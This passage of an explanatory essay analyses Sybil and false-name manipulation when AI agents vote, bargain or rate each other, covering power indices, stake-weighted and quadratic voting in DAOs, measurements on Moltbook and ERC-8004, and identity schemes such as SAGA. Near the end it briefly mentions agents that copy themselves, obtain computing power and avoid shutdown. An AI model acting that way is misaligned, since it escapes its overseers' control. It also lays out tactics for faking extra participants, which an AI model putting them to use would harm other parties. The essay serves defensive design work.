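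The coin-flip rule removes the reason to vote twice, but extra identities become valuable again once voters can be paid to change their votes. Under the Nash solution, the firms split the $20,000 surplus from this deal equally, so A receives $10,000 plus a third of the surplus, or about $16,700. If A adds a copy and each identity bargains over its vote, A receives half the surplus and its payment rises to $20,000. A stranger could also register, claim to prefer Y and ask for money to change its vote.

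Dividing money per head without checking identities is also expensive. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) shows that when identities are free, a rule can do this safely only if the total payment shrinks as more identities register. Each newcomer must at least halve the payment per identity, so that two identities never receive more than one would have. With *n* identities, the group can receive at most *n*/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the money. The three firms would get $30,000 each and lose the remaining $30,000. Ten parties would lose 98% of the money.

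Even then, A could harm B and C at no cost to itself. If it added a copy, each identity would get $15,000, so A would still have $30,000 in total, but B and C would each lose half of their payment. A could threaten to do this unless they paid it. The firms would also be tempted to ignore the rule and share the money it withholds.

Charging for identities doesn't solve the problem if everyone can buy them. When *n* parties compete for a sum split equally among identities, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find that each buys about (*n* − 1)/*n*² times the sum divided by the price of an identity, so the total wasted on identities is about the same at any price. At $1,000 each, the three firms would buy 26 or 27 apiece and together spend about $80,000 to divide $120,000. At one cent each, they would buy about 2.7 million apiece and again spend about $80,000.

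Payments are more useful for deciding who gets an asset. The firms can hold a *second-price auction* to decide which of them takes over the whole data set. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An extra bid from the same firm cannot lower the price, though it may raise it. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* that this is the only method that always allocates the whole asset, treats bidders alike and gives them no reason to misstate its value or add identities. Other methods also work if it is enough that bidders would not gain from cheating on average, given what they expect honest rivals to bid. One such method is to hold a lottery when there are few bidders and an auction otherwise.

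An auction cannot divide the $120,000, because each firm would bid up to $120,000 and the winner would gain nothing. When the firms auction their data set to one another, they still have to decide who gets the winning bidder's payment. If they share it per head, A again has a reason to register copies.

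## Weighting votes by stake

B and C could stop counting identities and weight each vote by a *stake*, a scarce quantity such as money, shares or computing power. Suppose each firm supplied a third of the data by value and gets two votes for it. A can start a hundred copies of its agent, but they bring no new data, so A can only spread the same two votes over more names. A majority is four of the six votes, so A still needs B or C to reach it, and its first copy no longer makes it a veto player.

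The draw for who proposes also needs to be weighted by stake, because a draw among identities would still give A extra turns through its copy. With a weighted draw, A proposes a third of the time however many names it uses, and it expects a third of the money under both majority rule and unanimity.

### When splitting changes power

Voting power often differs from a voter's share of the votes. For example, if a decision needs all six votes, a firm with one vote can block it as easily as a firm with four. Splitting a fixed number of votes can therefore change their combined power.

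A *weighted voting game* gives each voter a weight and sets a quota. A coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota. A *power index* measures how often a voter's support decides the outcome, and theorists mostly use two of them:

- The *Shapley-Shubik index* is the Shapley value applied to votes. Voters join one at a time, and the one who brings the total up to the quota is *pivotal*. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.
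- The *Banzhaf index* ignores the order. It counts the losing coalitions that a voter would turn into winning ones by joining, and divides this by the sum of the counts for all voters.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) works through a case that matches the three firms. Three voters have two votes each, and one of them, here called A, splits into two identities with one vote each. Before the split, A has a third of the power at every quota in the table.

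| Votes needed, out of 6 | A's Shapley-Shubik power after the split | A's Banzhaf power after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a quota of six, nothing passes without all four identities, so each has a quarter of the power and A has half.

At a quota of five, B and C have four votes between them and need one more. Only A could supply it before the split, but now either of A's identities can, so neither is essential. An identity is pivotal only if it comes third and A's other identity comes last, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. A's Shapley-Shubik power therefore falls from a third to a sixth.

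At a quota of four, one of A's identities is pivotal when it comes third and either B or C comes last. This happens in 8 of the 24 orders, so A's combined share is a third.

If the firms divided the $120,000 by the Shapley-Shubik index, the split would change A's payment from $40,000 to $60,000, $20,000 or $40,000, depending on the quota. The split would not affect a plain yes-or-no vote, because A would still cast two votes. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) also distinguishes a bloc's influence on decisions, which may survive a split unchanged, from the money it can extract for its support. A's loss at a quota of five also depends on dividing the money by the index. In open negotiation, A's loyal copies would not undercut each other, so B and C would still have to pay A's price for the fifth vote.

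### How much a split can gain or lose

Aziz and colleagues proved limits on what a voter can gain or lose by splitting in two. In a game that starts with *n* voters, the two identities together have at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the original Shapley-Shubik power, which is less than double. They have at least 2/(*n* + 1) times the original power, so the loss can be very large with many voters. With three voters the limits are 3/2 and 1/2, which the firms reach at quotas of six and five respectively.

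The lower limit has a short proof. In any order where A was pivotal, A can be replaced by its two identities side by side. One of them must then be pivotal, whichever goes first. Each such order therefore yields two new ones in which an identity of A is pivotal, while the total number of orders grows by a factor of *n* + 1.

Measured by the Banzhaf index, a two-way split can at most double a voter's power. It can reduce that power by at most a factor of about *n*, and in the worst example Aziz and colleagues found, the loss grew with the square root of *n*.

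Whether a voter gains power by splitting can depend on which index is used. Suppose one voter has two votes, four others have one each, and the quota is five. The larger voter has 2/5 of the Shapley-Shubik power but only 5/17 of the Banzhaf power. If it splits into two identities with one vote each, all six identities have equal power and its two together have 1/3 by either index, which is less Shapley-Shubik power than before but more Banzhaf power.

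Finding a beneficial split is NP-hard in general, even if the voter can only split into two equal halves. This difficulty offered little protection when Aziz and colleagues tested random games with 5 to 24 voters and weights averaging 200. Trying every whole-number split in two found a beneficial one in more than 95% of games under the Shapley-Shubik index and more than 92% under the Banzhaf index. Most splits hurt the voter who made them, so a party that splits without doing the calculation will probably lose power, but an agent can do the calculation easily.

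### Many names and a minimum stake

Splitting into more than two identities can bring much larger gains. In *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, Aziz and Paterson (2009) considered a voter who adds *m* identities to a game that starts with *n* voters and requires unanimity. Every identity has equal power in such a game, so the voter's total power rises from 1/*n* to (*m* + 1)/(*n* + *m*). With ten identities against B and C, A would have 10/12 of the power, which is two and a half times what it started with and the same as its share under the Nash bargaining solution. Aziz and Paterson note that everyone has the same reason to split, and that if all do so equally, they have equal power again.

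A minimum stake per identity limits how much A gains by splitting. If every identity must hold at least one of the six votes, A can have at most two identities and half of the power. If the minimum is 1% of all stake, A can have 33 identities, and its power rises to 33/35, or 94%. The minimum prevents A from splitting only if it exceeds a sixth of all stake, which is half of what A holds. A minimum that high also shuts out honest parties with smaller stakes.

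In Gafni and colleagues' model, small voters have one vote each and can't split, while big voters have two or more votes and can divide them among several identities in whole numbers. They found that the big voters' combined Shapley-Shubik power is never more than twice their combined share of the votes, whatever the quota, however many of them split, and however many identities they use. Big voters who hold 10% of the votes can therefore never have more than 20% of the power.

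The limit protects small voters as a group. It does not protect B and C if they are big voters themselves, because the three firms' combined share is then 100%. It also does not limit any single big voter in this way. If three voters have 1, 2 and 97 votes and a decision needs all 100, the voter with 2% of the votes has a third of the power.

The result seems to hold when the minimum stake is above one vote. Gafni and colleagues checked every small game with minimum stakes from 2 to 11 votes, and the big voters' power never reached twice their share.

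The Banzhaf index has no such limit. In one of their examples, one voter has 3,200 votes, 64,000 others have one each, and a decision needs half of all the votes. If each small voter is equally likely to be for or against, about 32,000 will be in favour, give or take a few hundred. The big voter's 3,200 votes are then almost certain to decide the result, so it has nearly all of the Banzhaf power with less than 5% of the votes. If this group paid its members by the index, the big voter would get almost everything, even if nobody used a false name.

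### Dividing money in proportion to stake

Groups can avoid power indices by paying each identity in proportion to its stake. If the total stake is *S* and A splits its own stake *s* into *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *sₖ*, its identities together receive

*s*₁/*S* + *s*₂/*S* + … + *sₖ*/*S* = *s*/*S*

A would have received the same under one name. Reading the equation from right to left shows that merging doesn't change the total either.

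Other formulas fail one of these tests. Suppose the three firms have equal stakes and divide the money in proportion to the square roots of the stakes. If A splits its stake in half, its payment rises from $40,000 to about $49,700. If they use squares instead, A gains nothing by splitting, but B and C could merge and collect $96,000 together instead of $80,000.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that proportional division is the only rule that meets five conditions:

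1. Nobody has to pay in.
2. The rule hands out the whole sum.
3. Names make no difference.
4. Nobody gains by splitting.
5. No group can merge and share its winnings in proportion to its members' stakes so that every member gains.

If the rule doesn't have to pay out all the money, and the last condition is made slightly stricter, the only other possible rules are scaled-down versions of proportional division. The fraction they pay out never falls as the total stake grows.

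The theorem assumes that participants care only about their average payment. Chen and colleagues were studying Bitcoin, where computer owners compete to solve a puzzle and the winner takes the whole reward. An owner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power, so a small owner might wait 20 years for its first reward. Owners who dislike risk therefore pool their machines and share the winnings. Chen and colleagues proved that if participants are averse to risk, no lottery that pays anything can treat names alike and prevent both splitting and pooling. Dividing the reward in proportion to stake still meets all the conditions, so the three firms should divide the $120,000 rather than draw lots for it.

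Money also suits this rule because a dollar is worth the same to all three firms. Pan and colleagues consider proportional division reasonable when everyone values the prize equally and knows it. The rule works less well for a prize such as the right to add the next batch of transactions to a blockchain, which is worth more to participants with private access to some of the transactions. Ethereum now has a resale market for this right, and a few firms dominate it.

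Bargaining can lead to proportional division without a formula. When agreement must be unanimous, each party's expected share equals its chance of proposing, so choosing the proposer with probability proportional to stake gives each party its share of the stake on average. If every party proposes equally often, the parties will not choose proportional division by themselves. A firm that owns 5% of the data would get $6,000 from the formula, but if the sale needs its consent, the Nash solution gives it $40,000. The firm would accept the formula only if it had agreed to it in advance or had some other reason to.

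### Why quadratic voting needs identity

Weighting votes by stake lets the largest holder outvote many small ones. *Quadratic voting*, a well-known attempt to soften this, charges *V*² credits for *V* votes, so each vote costs more than the last. Voters buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who cares twice as much about the result therefore buys about twice as many votes, at four times the cost.

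Under quadratic pricing, ten votes cost 100 credits if cast under one name but only 10 if split across ten names, because a single vote costs 1² = 1 credit. The economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, who proved that quadratic pricing is efficient under certain conditions, assumed that each voter has a single verified identity. They warned against using it for high-stakes decisions without such verification, according to Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*.

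Bennett and colleagues asked whether fees could replace the identity check. They studied *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), in which holders of a tradable token vote on how to run a piece of software and spend its funds. Holders keep their tokens in accounts called wallets, and anyone can open as many as they like. Under quadratic voting, a wallet with *x* tokens casts √*x* votes.

Suppose it costs *c* tokens to fund another wallet and vote with it. An attacker with *a* tokens who puts *x* in each wallet can afford *a*/(*x* + *c*) wallets, which together cast

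*a*√*x*/(*x* + *c*) votes

The attacker gets the most votes, *a*/(2√*c*), by putting as many tokens into each wallet as the wallet costs (*x* = *c*). With 10,000 tokens and a wallet cost of a hundredth of a token, the attacker gets 50,000 votes. An honest holder with 10,000 tokens in one wallet casts 100 votes, so it would take 500 such holders to match the attacker.

Raising the fee doesn't restore the intended effect. Quadrupling it halves the attacker's votes, but the votes still grow in proportion to the attacker's tokens. Bennett and colleagues proved that any rule based only on wallet balances has this weakness. If some balance earns a vote, an attacker can fill one wallet after another with that balance. A minimum balance or a fixed fee only makes each vote more expensive. A fee that rose steeply with each extra wallet could work, but the organisation would have to know which wallets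 belong to the same person.

They then replayed the ten latest proposals in each of five DAOs. On Uniswap, a trading platform, an attacker would have needed $302.6 million on average to match all the votes cast with one vote per token, but $74,900 under quadratic voting if the tokens were split across many wallets. In a single wallet, the same $74,900 would have produced 0.38% of the votes needed. In the other four DAOs, quadratic voting made the attack at least 1,172 times cheaper.

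The replay assumes that honest voters keep their tokens where they are and don't turn out in greater numbers to resist. If they all split their tokens the way the attacker does, votes would again be proportional to tokens and quadratic voting would achieve nothing. Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring each proposal to pass two votes, one weighted by the square root of tokens and one by tokens, much as some legal rules count both heads and value. The attacker would then have to pay full price for the tokens needed to win the second vote.

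### What should count as stake?

Tokens and money are easy to measure and far more expensive to accumulate than identities. At one cent per identity, outvoting 100 people in a headcount costs about a dollar. Outvoting the usual participants on Uniswap, where each token carries one vote, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, although the buyer might recover much of that by selling the tokens afterwards.

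Weighting votes by computing power is a stranger choice when the voters are software agents, because copies run on computing power too. A party with ten times as many machines would get ten times as many votes without starting any copies. It would gain nothing by dividing its machines among several names, but the party able to make the most copies would still get the most votes. A party could also rent more machines for the day of the vote.

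Votes could instead depend on what each party contributes. For the three firms, this would be the value of their data, and a copy of A's agent owns no data. In a project that needs continuing work, A's copies could earn votes by doing some of it, but the group would at least benefit from that work. Contributions are hard to measure, however. A could pad its tables if the firms counted rows of data, and anyone they hired to judge quality would effectively decide how many votes each firm gets.

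### Rule by the largest holders

If A supplied 51% of the data by value, it would win every majority vote without copying itself. Voting power is often nearly this concentrated in organisations that vote by tokens. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of them. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together control 76.2% of the voting power.

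*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one holder has nearly everything. For token ownership, it was above 0.99 in Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap. These figures compare wallets, so they measure inequality between people only roughly. They miss some concentration when one person owns many wallets, and exaggerate it when an exchange holds thousands of customers' tokens in a single wallet.

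Low turnout gives large holders even more power. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a typical vote. A newcomer with slightly more than 5% of tokens could outvote everyone who usually participates.

Large holders may also gain from writing proposals, since most of these organisations require a minimum balance to submit one. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that voters' choices are systematically associated with the option the proposal's author chose and with an option's position on the ballot.

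Rule by the largest holders is easier to defend when stake measures what people have at risk. If a bad sale would cost A $51,000 and B and C $24,500 each, A should arguably have more say. The argument is much weaker if the holders can sell before the damage shows, or if the decision mainly affects people with no stake.

### Bought and borrowed votes

Copying an agent doesn't create more stake, but a party can buy or borrow stake just long enough to vote. Pahari and colleagues describe a user who bought a large number of Aave tokens and held them only during two votes. They also cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of these, the attackers bought tokens on the open market and used the votes to take the treasury. Someone who borrows tokens and returns them after the vote has influence without bearing the consequences, which removes the main reason for weighting votes by stake.

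The usual defence is to make voters lock up their tokens for a time, so that they lose money if their decision lowers the price. None of the organisations in the sample that required this had suffered such an attack. But locking is unpopular. In Curve, another trading platform, voters get the most power by locking their tokens for four years, so many holders hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes, passes on most of the profits and gives the holder a tradable substitute. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, and another, Aura, controls 65% in a similar organisation called Balancer.

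Exchanges pose a similar problem. On average they hold more than 10% of the tokens that could be used to vote. In 2022 the largest exchange, Binance, registered to vote in Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues propose that exchanges pass the votes on to their customers in proportion to the tokens each owns.

A group could also ask each agent for a deposit and keep it if the agent misbehaves. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, regard such deposits as a weaker form of trust that may be enough for lower-risk assistive agents. A wealthy party can post a deposit for every copy and get it all back, so deposits tie up money without making copies much more expensive. Someone must also decide what counts as misbehaviour, and if the offence is voting under several names, they must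 find out who controls those names.

### Parties with much to lose and little to put up

Suppose the firms' data include the medical records of 10,000 patients. The patients own no part of the data set and have put up no money, so they have no votes on the sale, although a leak could hurt them more than anyone else.

Weighting votes by exposure to harm would give patients a say. A copy of A's agent has no medical records, so it would add no weight, and patients can't lend their exposure to someone else as they could lend a token. But it is hard to decide how many votes a privacy risk should get against a firm's $40,000, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their exposure. The firms would also have to check that nobody registered the same patient twice, and weighting by stake was meant to replace that kind of identity check.

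The firms could divide the money by stake and give the patients, as a group, one veto over the terms that affect them, such as resale. Copying agents would not create more vetoes. But the patients would still have to decide when to use theirs, and since their claims are roughly equal, they would probably do so by counting heads.

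## Identifying agents and counting their principals

If B and C could tell that all of A's agents work for A, they could count A once. Open systems for AI agents usually lack this information, and two measurements from 2026 show how much the number of accounts can then differ from the number of people behind them.

### Two systems that counted accounts

The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook*, published in early 2026, that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook. Its researchers found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The database had no access rules, so the key gave access to all of it, including the records of agents and their owners. The true number of people may be lower, because a person with two owner accounts would be counted twice.

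Moltbook did not limit how many agents an owner could register, so one owner could have added millions with a simple loop. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was software, so a human could post as one by sending the site an ordinary web request.

ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registries that give each agent an identity and let other accounts rate it, so a stranger can check the ratings before doing business with it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

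The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but it recognises an owner only by wallet address, so the owner can open a new wallet, send it a little money and post a rating from there. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that sent that first payment, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source and recalculated every agent's score without their ratings.

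| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from them | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for affected agents that kept some ratings | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Removing the flagged ratings lowered scores only on Ethereum. On BSC and Base, most rated agents were left with no score because nobody else had rated them. BSC had just 76 reviewers, and about 45 of them produced nearly all of its 29,444 ratings. The largest groups worked through long lists of agents and repeatedly gave the same scores and labels, which suggests automated mass production of ratings more than favours for particular agents.

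A shared funder does not prove that two reviewers have the same principal, because an exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. A careful cheat can also avoid being flagged by funding each wallet from a different source, so the flagged shares could be too high or too low.

Counting registrations by address can also make many owners look like one. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each principal's influence instead of each address's, but this requires a way to identify the principals.

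### Instance, model, operator or principal

Even people who write identity standards disagree about what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how existing standards blur the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. A forum that takes votes or runs a negotiation could also identify an agent by its model, by the *operator* that runs it, or by its principal.

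Suppose A has four copies, two at each of two hosting companies. B's agent runs at one of these companies and C's at the other. A and B use the same AI model, while C uses a different one.

| What counts as one participant | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | 6 | A has four of the six votes |
| A model | 2 | A and B have to share a vote |
| An operator | 2 | A shares one vote with B and the other with C |
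| A principal | 3 | Each firm has one vote |

Only the last count stays the same when A starts another copy, changes its model or moves to another host. Knowing the instance still helps establish which copy made a mistake, and knowing the model helps judge whether two agents' reports are independent evidence.

### Why someone has to vouch for identities

Participants might try to work out for themselves which identities are separate. Douceur considered this problem for computers that know each other only through the messages they exchange. Such a computer can test strangers directly or accept identities that others vouch for.

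A direct test of whether identities belong to different agents might give each identity a puzzle that takes all of an ordinary machine's computing power to solve before a deadline. An agent with ten times that power could solve ten puzzles and pass as ten participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or an agent can use one machine to solve the puzzles under one name after another. Having members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either, because if three members can admit a newcomer, an agent with three false identities in the group can admit as many more as it likes.

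This is why Douceur thought a central authority necessary except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about equal resources and coordination. Equal resources are an especially poor assumption for AI agents, because a large firm may have thousands of times as much computing power as the person it is bargaining with.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by a trusted authority was the most commonly cited remedy. It is the only approach that could eliminate the attacks completely, but the authority must ensure that nobody gets two certificates. Douceur offers no method for this. The authority needs evidence from outside the network, such as a passport or an entry in a company register.

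### From a verified principal to one seat

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system in which users register their agents with a central service, the Provider. A forum could use it to give each principal one seat:

1. **Verification.** A opens an account with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms who is opening it. A also gets a certificate that links its name to a *public key*. Anyone can use this key to check a signature that A makes with the matching private key.
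2. **Delegation.** For each agent, A signs a statement that lists the agent's identifier, network address and keys. The identifier begins with A's own, as in "firmA:negotiator". The Provider checks the statement and adds its signature.
3. **Presentation.** The agent sends the signed record to the forum and proves that it holds the private key that belongs to it.
4. **Merging.** The forum reads the principal's name in the record and puts every agent with that name in the same seat.

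SAGA covers verification, delegation and the presentation of records between agents. Merging each principal's agents into one seat is an addition to SAGA. Each seat gets one vote, one place in the draw for proposals and one share of any money that the parties divide per head. If A's agents disagree, the forum can follow the one that A has named as its spokesperson, while the others read contracts or prepare offers. A then expects $40,000 whether it has one agent or ten, under either majority rule or unanimity.

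An unregistered copy would not help A, because it has only its parent's keys and so appears under its parent's identity. An agent also cannot open a new account for its copies, because the Provider accepts only verified humans as users.

Syros and colleagues write that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because every agent must register and have a unique identifier. This isn't enough for a headcount, because a user can register agents on several devices. Each agent has its own identifier, so they would count as several participants unless they were merged into one.

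SAGA relies on the identity service to certify that a user is human, but a forum also needs the service to check that the same human has not already registered under another name. SAGA identifies users by e-mail address, and many people have more than one. Each of a firm's employees could also open an account, so a negotiation among firms would need either accounts for firms or a rule that groups employees under their employer.

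SAGA's checks added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, with the agents and the Provider on different continents.

### Personhood credentials and delegation standards

*Proof of personhood* addresses the gap that SAGA leaves to the identity service. Reid and colleagues describe it as giving each human principal at most one root credential, and recommend binding each agent to such a principal so that others can see which agents share one. An issuer might check state documents, or a phone number or credit card that required an identity check to obtain. Other systems scan people's irises, or have everyone attend gatherings held at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once.

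A personhood credential can hide its holder's name by producing a different pseudonym for each forum but always the same one within a forum. The forum can then count all of a person's agents as one without learning who the person is, and two forums cannot match their lists. This works well for a vote among people but badly for a negotiation among firms, because a firm with 200 employees can supply 200 real credential holders.

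The standards under discussion in late 2026 have other aims. Flanagan describes work by two IETF groups. OAuth deals with how people authorise software to act for them, and WIMSE deals with the identities of running programs. An exploratory session called AUDIT also covered tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Reasons for identifying agents include establishing who is liable for a mistake, blocking malicious requests and giving agents a more suitable service.

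A hotel needs to know that an agent may spend the traveller's money, but it doesn't need to know how many other agents the traveller has. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. This is good for privacy, but it means that even if a delegation standard worked perfectly, a forum could still be unable to tell whether two agents have the same principal.

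Payment systems have a similar limitation. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant and the banks can tell that an agent is paying. The banks have presumably verified their customers' identities, but a customer can hold cards from several banks.

### How A could still get extra seats

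A could move part of its data into a shell company, which would have genuine papers and its own claim to a seat. A second seat is worth $20,000 to A when everyone must agree, and about $61,500 under majority rule at a discount factor of 0.9. Either sum would easily cover the cost of setting up the company.

The forum could merge companies that have the same owner, but it must decide how much ownership is enough. Suppose it merges a company with A only if A owns more than half of that company. A could then own 49% of a front company and let a friend own the rest. If all four companies have to agree and get $30,000 each, A collects its own $30,000 plus $14,700 from the front company. The total of $44,700 is more than the $40,000 A would get without the front company. A no longer gains if it owns a third or less of the front company. Under majority rule, A might gain even with that smaller share,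 because it also benefits from the front company's vote.

A could instead pay real people to lend their names, as some campaigners have done by recruiting real shareholders to vote in company meetings. With agents, the lenders do not have to attend. They register, hand over their credentials and let A's loyal copies act in their place. B cannot win the lenders over during the talks because B never speaks to them.

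Verification still helps because it raises the price of an identity from a cent to whatever a person charges for their name. If the money is divided per head, A would buy two names if they cost $10,000 each, but none if they cost more than $20,000, which is what A gains from the first. If names cost less than that, a penalty can make up the difference. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a fine of $200,000 per name would deter A even if names were free and A could keep its gains.

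The forum could also make borrowed names less reliable for A by letting every principal secretly overrule their agent until voting closes. A would then pay for votes that the lenders could take back. This protection fails if A can make the lenders hand over the only device or key they can use to overrule their agents.

Stealing an agent's identity does not change the number of principals, so counting principals will not detect it. The exposed Moltbook database contained login credentials for every agent, and Wiz found that anyone could have taken over any account. Some agents had also sent each other keys to unrelated services in private messages. Owners can also legally transfer ERC-8004 identities, because each one is a token.

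SAGA assumes that nobody steals a user's credentials. If an attacker takes over a single agent, the damage is limited because the agent's permissions to contact others expire after a set time or number of requests. Cancelling a stolen credential is harder in a system without a central provider. Reid and colleagues say such systems have no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. They therefore make credentials expire quickly, which does not suit agents that run for months. If a vote takes seconds, a thief could still cast one with a credential that expires in an hour. A forum could wait a few days before making results final, so that principals can disown votes cast in their names.

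If B and C secretly agree to vote together, they can take nearly all the money under majority rule. Giving each principal one seat does not prevent this, because an identity check will correctly find two principals. Identity checks do help with a form of collusion that Reid and colleagues describe, in which one party poses as many independent decision-makers to evade competition enforcement. A regulator who can trace five apparent competitors to one principal knows that there is no competition among them.

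Reid and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns in accounts' behaviour and metadata, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. Such patterns are harder to interpret when agents run the accounts, because strangers who use the same model may have agents that write alike, and A can tell its copies to write differently. It is probably better to use the patterns to decide whom to investigate than to merge seats automatically.

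Some agents may have no principal to count. An agent may outlast the firm that launched it, or someone may set it up to act for itself. Reid and colleagues also consider agents that learn to copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. A forum can refuse a seat to any agent without a valid delegation, but this is difficult if the agent controls something the others need, such as the only key to an encrypted data table. The forum could then give one seat to whoever holds the key, however many copies of the agent share it.

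### The cost in privacy

Agents can reveal more about people than their web browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal much less. If several services can link an agent to the same person, those services can combine such details.

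Pseudonyms that differ between forums would prevent most of this linking, but they make shell companies harder to catch, because someone has to see the real names to discover that two companies have the same owner. The issuer could check the names and tell the forum only which agents to merge, so B and C would learn nothing else about them. The issuer would then hold a sensitive record of who owns which companies, and a service like SAGA's Provider can also observe which agents contact each other.

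### Who could issue the identities?

Three firms that already know each other can manage this problem by naming their agents in a contract, checking each other's entries in the company register and agreeing on penalties. It is much harder where agents meet strangers and no common authority governs them. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in August 2026, call these settings open environments.

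Researchers found that the technical standards for credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but they have no incentive to do so for agents they don't control. People who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Adoption is voluntary, so many agents have no identity that a stranger could verify.

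The closest precedent they identify is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to make secure connections to websites. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to set up an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on.

An exact equivalent of Let's Encrypt for agents would not be enough to count principals. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web domain, so someone with a hundred domains can get a hundred certificates. The service can be free and automatic partly because it doesn't have to find out whether two applicants are the same person. An issuer that had to find this out would need documents, biometric scans or staff.

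Governments already identify many of the principals when they issue passports and register companies. But in a negotiation among states, a government could issue its own agents as many false identities as it wanted. The parties would need either an issuer that none of them controls or a treaty that gives each state one seat, regardless of how many people it has registered.

### Copies with claims of their own

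A's negotiating agents would not need their own seats even if their interests mattered in themselves. If a copy deserved payment for its work, A could pay it out of A's share, as A would pay a human negotiator.

Copies are harder to count in elections, because voters represent themselves. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. The answer may differ between rights. Bostrom and Shulman propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which suggests that each copy has its own claim to protection from suffering. They also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities together, much as a person remains responsible for what they did years ago. A hundred copies could then share one vote while each kept its own right to decent treatment.

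Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies assumes there is a law on who may create minds and how many. They accept that enforcing it would require society to monitor privately owned computers capable of running such minds.

One objection to limiting the copies' votes is that it punishes them for something their creator did. A child doesn't lose the right to vote when its parents break the law. But the limit removes the reason to make the copies. If the state only fined the creator, the new voters would remain, and someone who cared enough about the election would pay the fine.

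The limit could be temporary, with each copy getting a full vote once it had lived apart from its creator for, say, 18 years. But Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could experience time at least thousands of times faster than humans do, given enough hardware. Even at a thousand times human speed, a copy would experience 18 years in less than a week, which would leave its creator plenty of time to prepare for an election. If the law counted calendar years instead, the copy would experience 18,000 years before it could vote.

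A more basic criticism is that human rights may be the wrong model. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls Bostrom and Shulman's list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and compares it to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world where the Declaration's basic categories no longer apply. If minds could copy, merge and delete themselves at will, a register of individual voters might be out of date within minutes. Counting each family of copies once would be more stable, but a family of a billion minds that no longer agreed with each other would have the same vote as a single human.

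## Share splitting in company votes

Some company votes require a majority of the shareholders voting as well as a majority by share value. The law counts each registered member as one head, however few shares they hold. A shareholder can therefore create extra heads by giving or lending single shares to other people, which lawyers call *share splitting*. Two courts have ruled on whether those extra heads count.

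### A majority of heads and 75% by value

A *scheme of arrangement* is a settlement between a company and its shareholders or creditors. Once a court approves it, it binds everyone, including those who voted against it. Bidders like schemes because they can acquire a whole company without every shareholder's consent. In an ordinary takeover offer, a bidder can force out the remaining shareholders only after acquiring 90% of the shares. Of the 51 British takeovers announced in 2016, 31 used a scheme, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills.

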